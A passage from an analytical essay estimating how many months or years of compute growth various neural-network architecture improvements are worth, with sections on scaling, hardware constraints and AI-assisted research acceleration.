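| Mixing recurrent and attention layers (35% saving) | Transformer | 1.54 | 3.7 months | 3.2 months |
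| Adding passes through a loop during training, at 10²⁰ FLOP (26% saving) | Standard Transformer | 1.36 | 2.6 months | 2.3 months |
| Adding layers during training, at 10²⁰ FLOP | Standard Transformer | 1.55 | 3.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Adding layers during training, projected to 10²⁵ FLOP | Standard Transformer | 2.7 | 8.4 months | 7.4 months |
| Transformer, near the scale of the experiments | LSTM | 29 | 2.4 years | 2.1 years |
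| Transformer, extrapolated to 2017 budgets | LSTM | 77 | 3.1 years | 2.7 years |

The two estimates for running layers twice come from *SMELT*. Those two and the estimate for the loop that adds passes during training are the only ones for a network that keeps processing the same input with the same weights, roughly as cortex does. They are worth less than three months. The largest, 1.36, is only slightly above the 1.25 that the boundary operator gives without a loop. The network that adds layers during training has separate weights for each layer, so its gain doesn't come from a loop.

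The computation needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown that Gundlach and colleagues recount. If computing grows 4.1-fold a year, that reduction is worth 2.7 years of growth. It took seven years, and it reflects every improvement in method, not only in architecture.

#### Why the times don't add up

Each multiplier depends on what the new design is compared with. The network with 7.4 billion weights that Chen and colleagues trained was 1.8 times as efficient as a standard Transformer with an up-to-date recipe, which is worth 5 months. It also needed about 20 times less computation than a version of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to do as well on a set of language tests, which is worth 2.1 years. Most of the difference between these two gains presumably comes from better data and training methods since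 2020, which anyone can use with a standard Transformer.

The choice of baseline can determine whether there seems to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasingly large computing budgets. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets rise. But they are twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer at every budget, so against that baseline the growth is zero.

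Adding the times in the table together can overstate the combined gain. The times would add if the gains multiplied in full, but gains often overlap. The separate improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured between the LSTM and the modern Transformer would add up to 2.2 years, but the measured total gain was 7.9 times, which is worth 1.5 years.

Most of these multipliers are also based on the loss in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. That later stage teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. An architecture could help there without lowering the pretraining loss, or the other way round.

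Gains from the later stage can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to models that reason at length before answering was equivalent to 10 times more pretraining computation, or 1.6 years of progress, though each answer takes more computation. Written reasoning is also a loop, since the model reads what it has already written, and it may be the most valuable loop in recent AI even though it needs no change to the layers.

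#### How the growth rate changes the answer

A better architecture is worth more time when computing budgets grow more slowly, because the same increase in computing takes longer to arrive. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor, but the rate may fall. Part of the growth has come from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of 1.4 a year. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that companies will reach this limit around 2027. If they don't compensate with more chips, growth could drop from a factor of 5 to about 3.6 a year. A multiplier of 1.55 would then be worth 4.1 months instead of 3.3.

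The effect is much larger for a university with a fixed budget. Its computation grows only as chips become cheaper, and the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a multiplier of 1.55 is worth 13 months of improvement in chips, and the 18% saving from a loop is worth 6 months. But if a gain increases with scale, as the Transformer's did, a small lab gets a smaller multiplier.

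The formula also leaves out other improvements made while a company waits. If other advances doubled efficiency each year, the 4.1 would become 8.2, and a multiplier of 1.55 would be worth only 2.5 months. Economists often combine hardware and algorithms in this way and call the result effective compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy, does so but lists as a drawback that a single number can't show how an algorithm's benefit varies with scale.

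### A head start or a faster pace

"Faster progress" can mean that each new ability arrives some months early, or that the months gained keep increasing.

A one-off gain multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every scale. For example, Chen and colleagues cite work showing that Muon, a newer method for adjusting a network's weights during training, is about 40% more efficient across scales than the usual method, AdamW. That gain brings later advances forward by about 3 months, and progress then continues at the same pace as before.

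A larger scaling exponent makes the loss fall faster as computing budgets grow. If the reducible loss is A × C^(−α) and compute C grows g-fold each year, the logarithm of that loss falls by α × ln(g) each year. With the same budget growth, two designs improve at speeds proportional to their exponents. The ratio of the Transformer's exponent to the LSTM's is 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39, so one year of growing budgets lowers the Transformer's reducible loss by the same factor as 1.39 years would lower the LSTM's. Over ten years, the Transformer's lead grows by 3.9 years of LSTM progress.

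Nothing since has come close to that. For the network that adds layers during training, the projected multiplier rises from 1.55 to 2.7 as computation grows 100,000-fold. Since ln(2.7/1.55)/ln(100,000) is about 0.05, the lead grows by 0.05 years each year, so gaining one more year would take twenty. The looped models in *SMELT* have a slightly better exponent, which also makes the pace about 5% faster, though Chen and colleagues found no such improvement from sharing weights alone.

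### What it would take to gain five or ten years

Solving the formula for the multiplier gives m = gᵗ. To bring progress forward by five years, a new design would have to be about 1,160 times as efficient at a growth factor of 4.1 per year, or 3,125 times at a factor of 5. For ten years, it would have to be about 1.3 million or 9.8 million times as efficient, respectively.

No experiment has shown an architectural gain large enough to save five or ten years. The largest gain measured near the scale of the tests is the Transformer's 29-fold advantage, and even extrapolating it to 2023 computing budgets gives only 352-fold. Saving five years would require a gain roughly equal to the 3,360-fold total that Gundlach and colleagues could account for from all the improvements in language modelling between 2012 and 2023. Saving ten years would require at least 60 times the older, probably inflated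 estimate of 22,000-fold for the same period.

Byrnes's forecast reaches this range. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He estimates that a brain-like AI would take about 10²¹, which is 500,000 times less and equivalent to eight or nine years of growth in training compute. He also expects that AI to be far more capable than Grok 4, so the multiplier at equal capability would be higher still. A gain this large would be unlike anything on record, which is a reason to doubt the forecast. It doesn't refute the forecast, because he is describing a kind of algorithm that nobody has tested.

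### Finding a design that works at full size

A promising design has to keep its advantage in models far larger than those researchers usually test. The largest run by Chen and colleagues used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 400,000 times as much.

Small differences in scaling matter a great deal when computation grows by eight orders of magnitude. A design with a multiplier of 0.8 at 10¹⁸ FLOP looks worse than a Transformer, but if the multiplier rises by 30% with every tenfold increase in computation, it reaches 6.5 at 10²⁶ FLOP. Another design might start at 1.5, lose 10% at every step, and end at 0.65. A researcher who tested both only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would choose the wrong one for large training runs.

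Larger tests reduce this risk, but few people can afford them. A run at one hundredth of Grok 4's scale would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 1,000 of them would need almost five months. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle do the same work in between two and three hours. The cost therefore mainly keeps universities and start-ups from checking a new idea at scale, while the largest companies have to decide how many ideas deserve such a test.

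A new design also starts with badly chosen settings. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers needed many years to learn how best to scale Transformers, and that other architectures might take a similar effort. Researchers also long believed that stochastic gradient descent, a simple training method, was inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, the method AdamW is based on. With the right settings, the difference turned out to be very small. A brain-like design could likewise fail its first tests because its settings were badly chosen.

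### Chips and software built for Transformers

A compute multiplier is based on the number of operations, but companies pay for chip time. Suppose a looped design needs 18% fewer operations than an ordinary Transformer but keeps the chip busy only 40% of the time, compared with 50% for the Transformer. Training then takes 0.82 × 50/40 = 1.025 times as long, so the looped design saves no time.

Engineers have spent years making Transformers run well on GPUs. Flash Attention, for example, computes attention in less time and with less energy for the same number of operations. A new architecture has to compete with these optimizations from the start. Short loops over depth have much less trouble doing so than LSTMs did, because they use the same layers as a Transformer. Chen and colleagues found that the advantages of their designs grew with scale, whether measured in training time or in operations.

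A design closer to cortex, with neurons that are mostly silent and loops that run for hundreds of steps, might need a different kind of chip. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, and designing and manufacturing a new chip would add to that. Over 2.1 years, training budgets grow 19-fold at the slower rate and 29-fold at the faster one. A design that had to wait that long for hardware would need a multiplier of about 20 to 30 to match a Transformer trained on the larger budget. Only the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer has given a multiplier that large, and the Transformer ran on existing GPUs.

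### Letting AI do the research

A computer can try designs much faster than people can. Nayebi and colleagues' search for a recurrent CNN tried about 7,000. A search of the same size for language models, with 10²⁰ FLOP for each design, would take 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/700 of Grok 4's training compute. A large company could easily afford this, and 1,000 H100s could finish it in three weeks. The harder problems are that the best design at 10²⁰ FLOP may not be the best at 10²⁶, and that a search can only find designs within the options it was given, which might not include Byrnes's unknown algorithm.

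AI agents that write their own code have fewer restrictions. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025, though its computing power had also grown.

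However, little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also expects computation to become a more important limit as other obstacles shrink. This limit particularly affects work on architecture, because an agent can write the code for a new design in minutes but must still wait for the large training run that tests it.

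OpenAI followed this in November with a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It estimates that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

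According to the report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas the company sampled from its work on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas. The change between the two models suggests AI is beginning to contribute to the kind of work that could produce a new architecture.

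The best outside estimate of the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. They also judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance.

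Benchmark scores and pretraining loss are different measures, so this comparison is rough. A year at 1.9 times the old pace gains almost 11 extra months of progress, and a year at 1.4 times gains almost 5. Either is more than the total gain from the loop in *SMELT*, and it repeats each year the faster pace lasts. Better architectures may already account for some of the faster pace, since companies rarely publish the designs of their newest models. If agents find a more brain-like design sooner than people would have, they will probably also find improvements to the Transformer sooner, and the new design will have to beat the improved Transformer.
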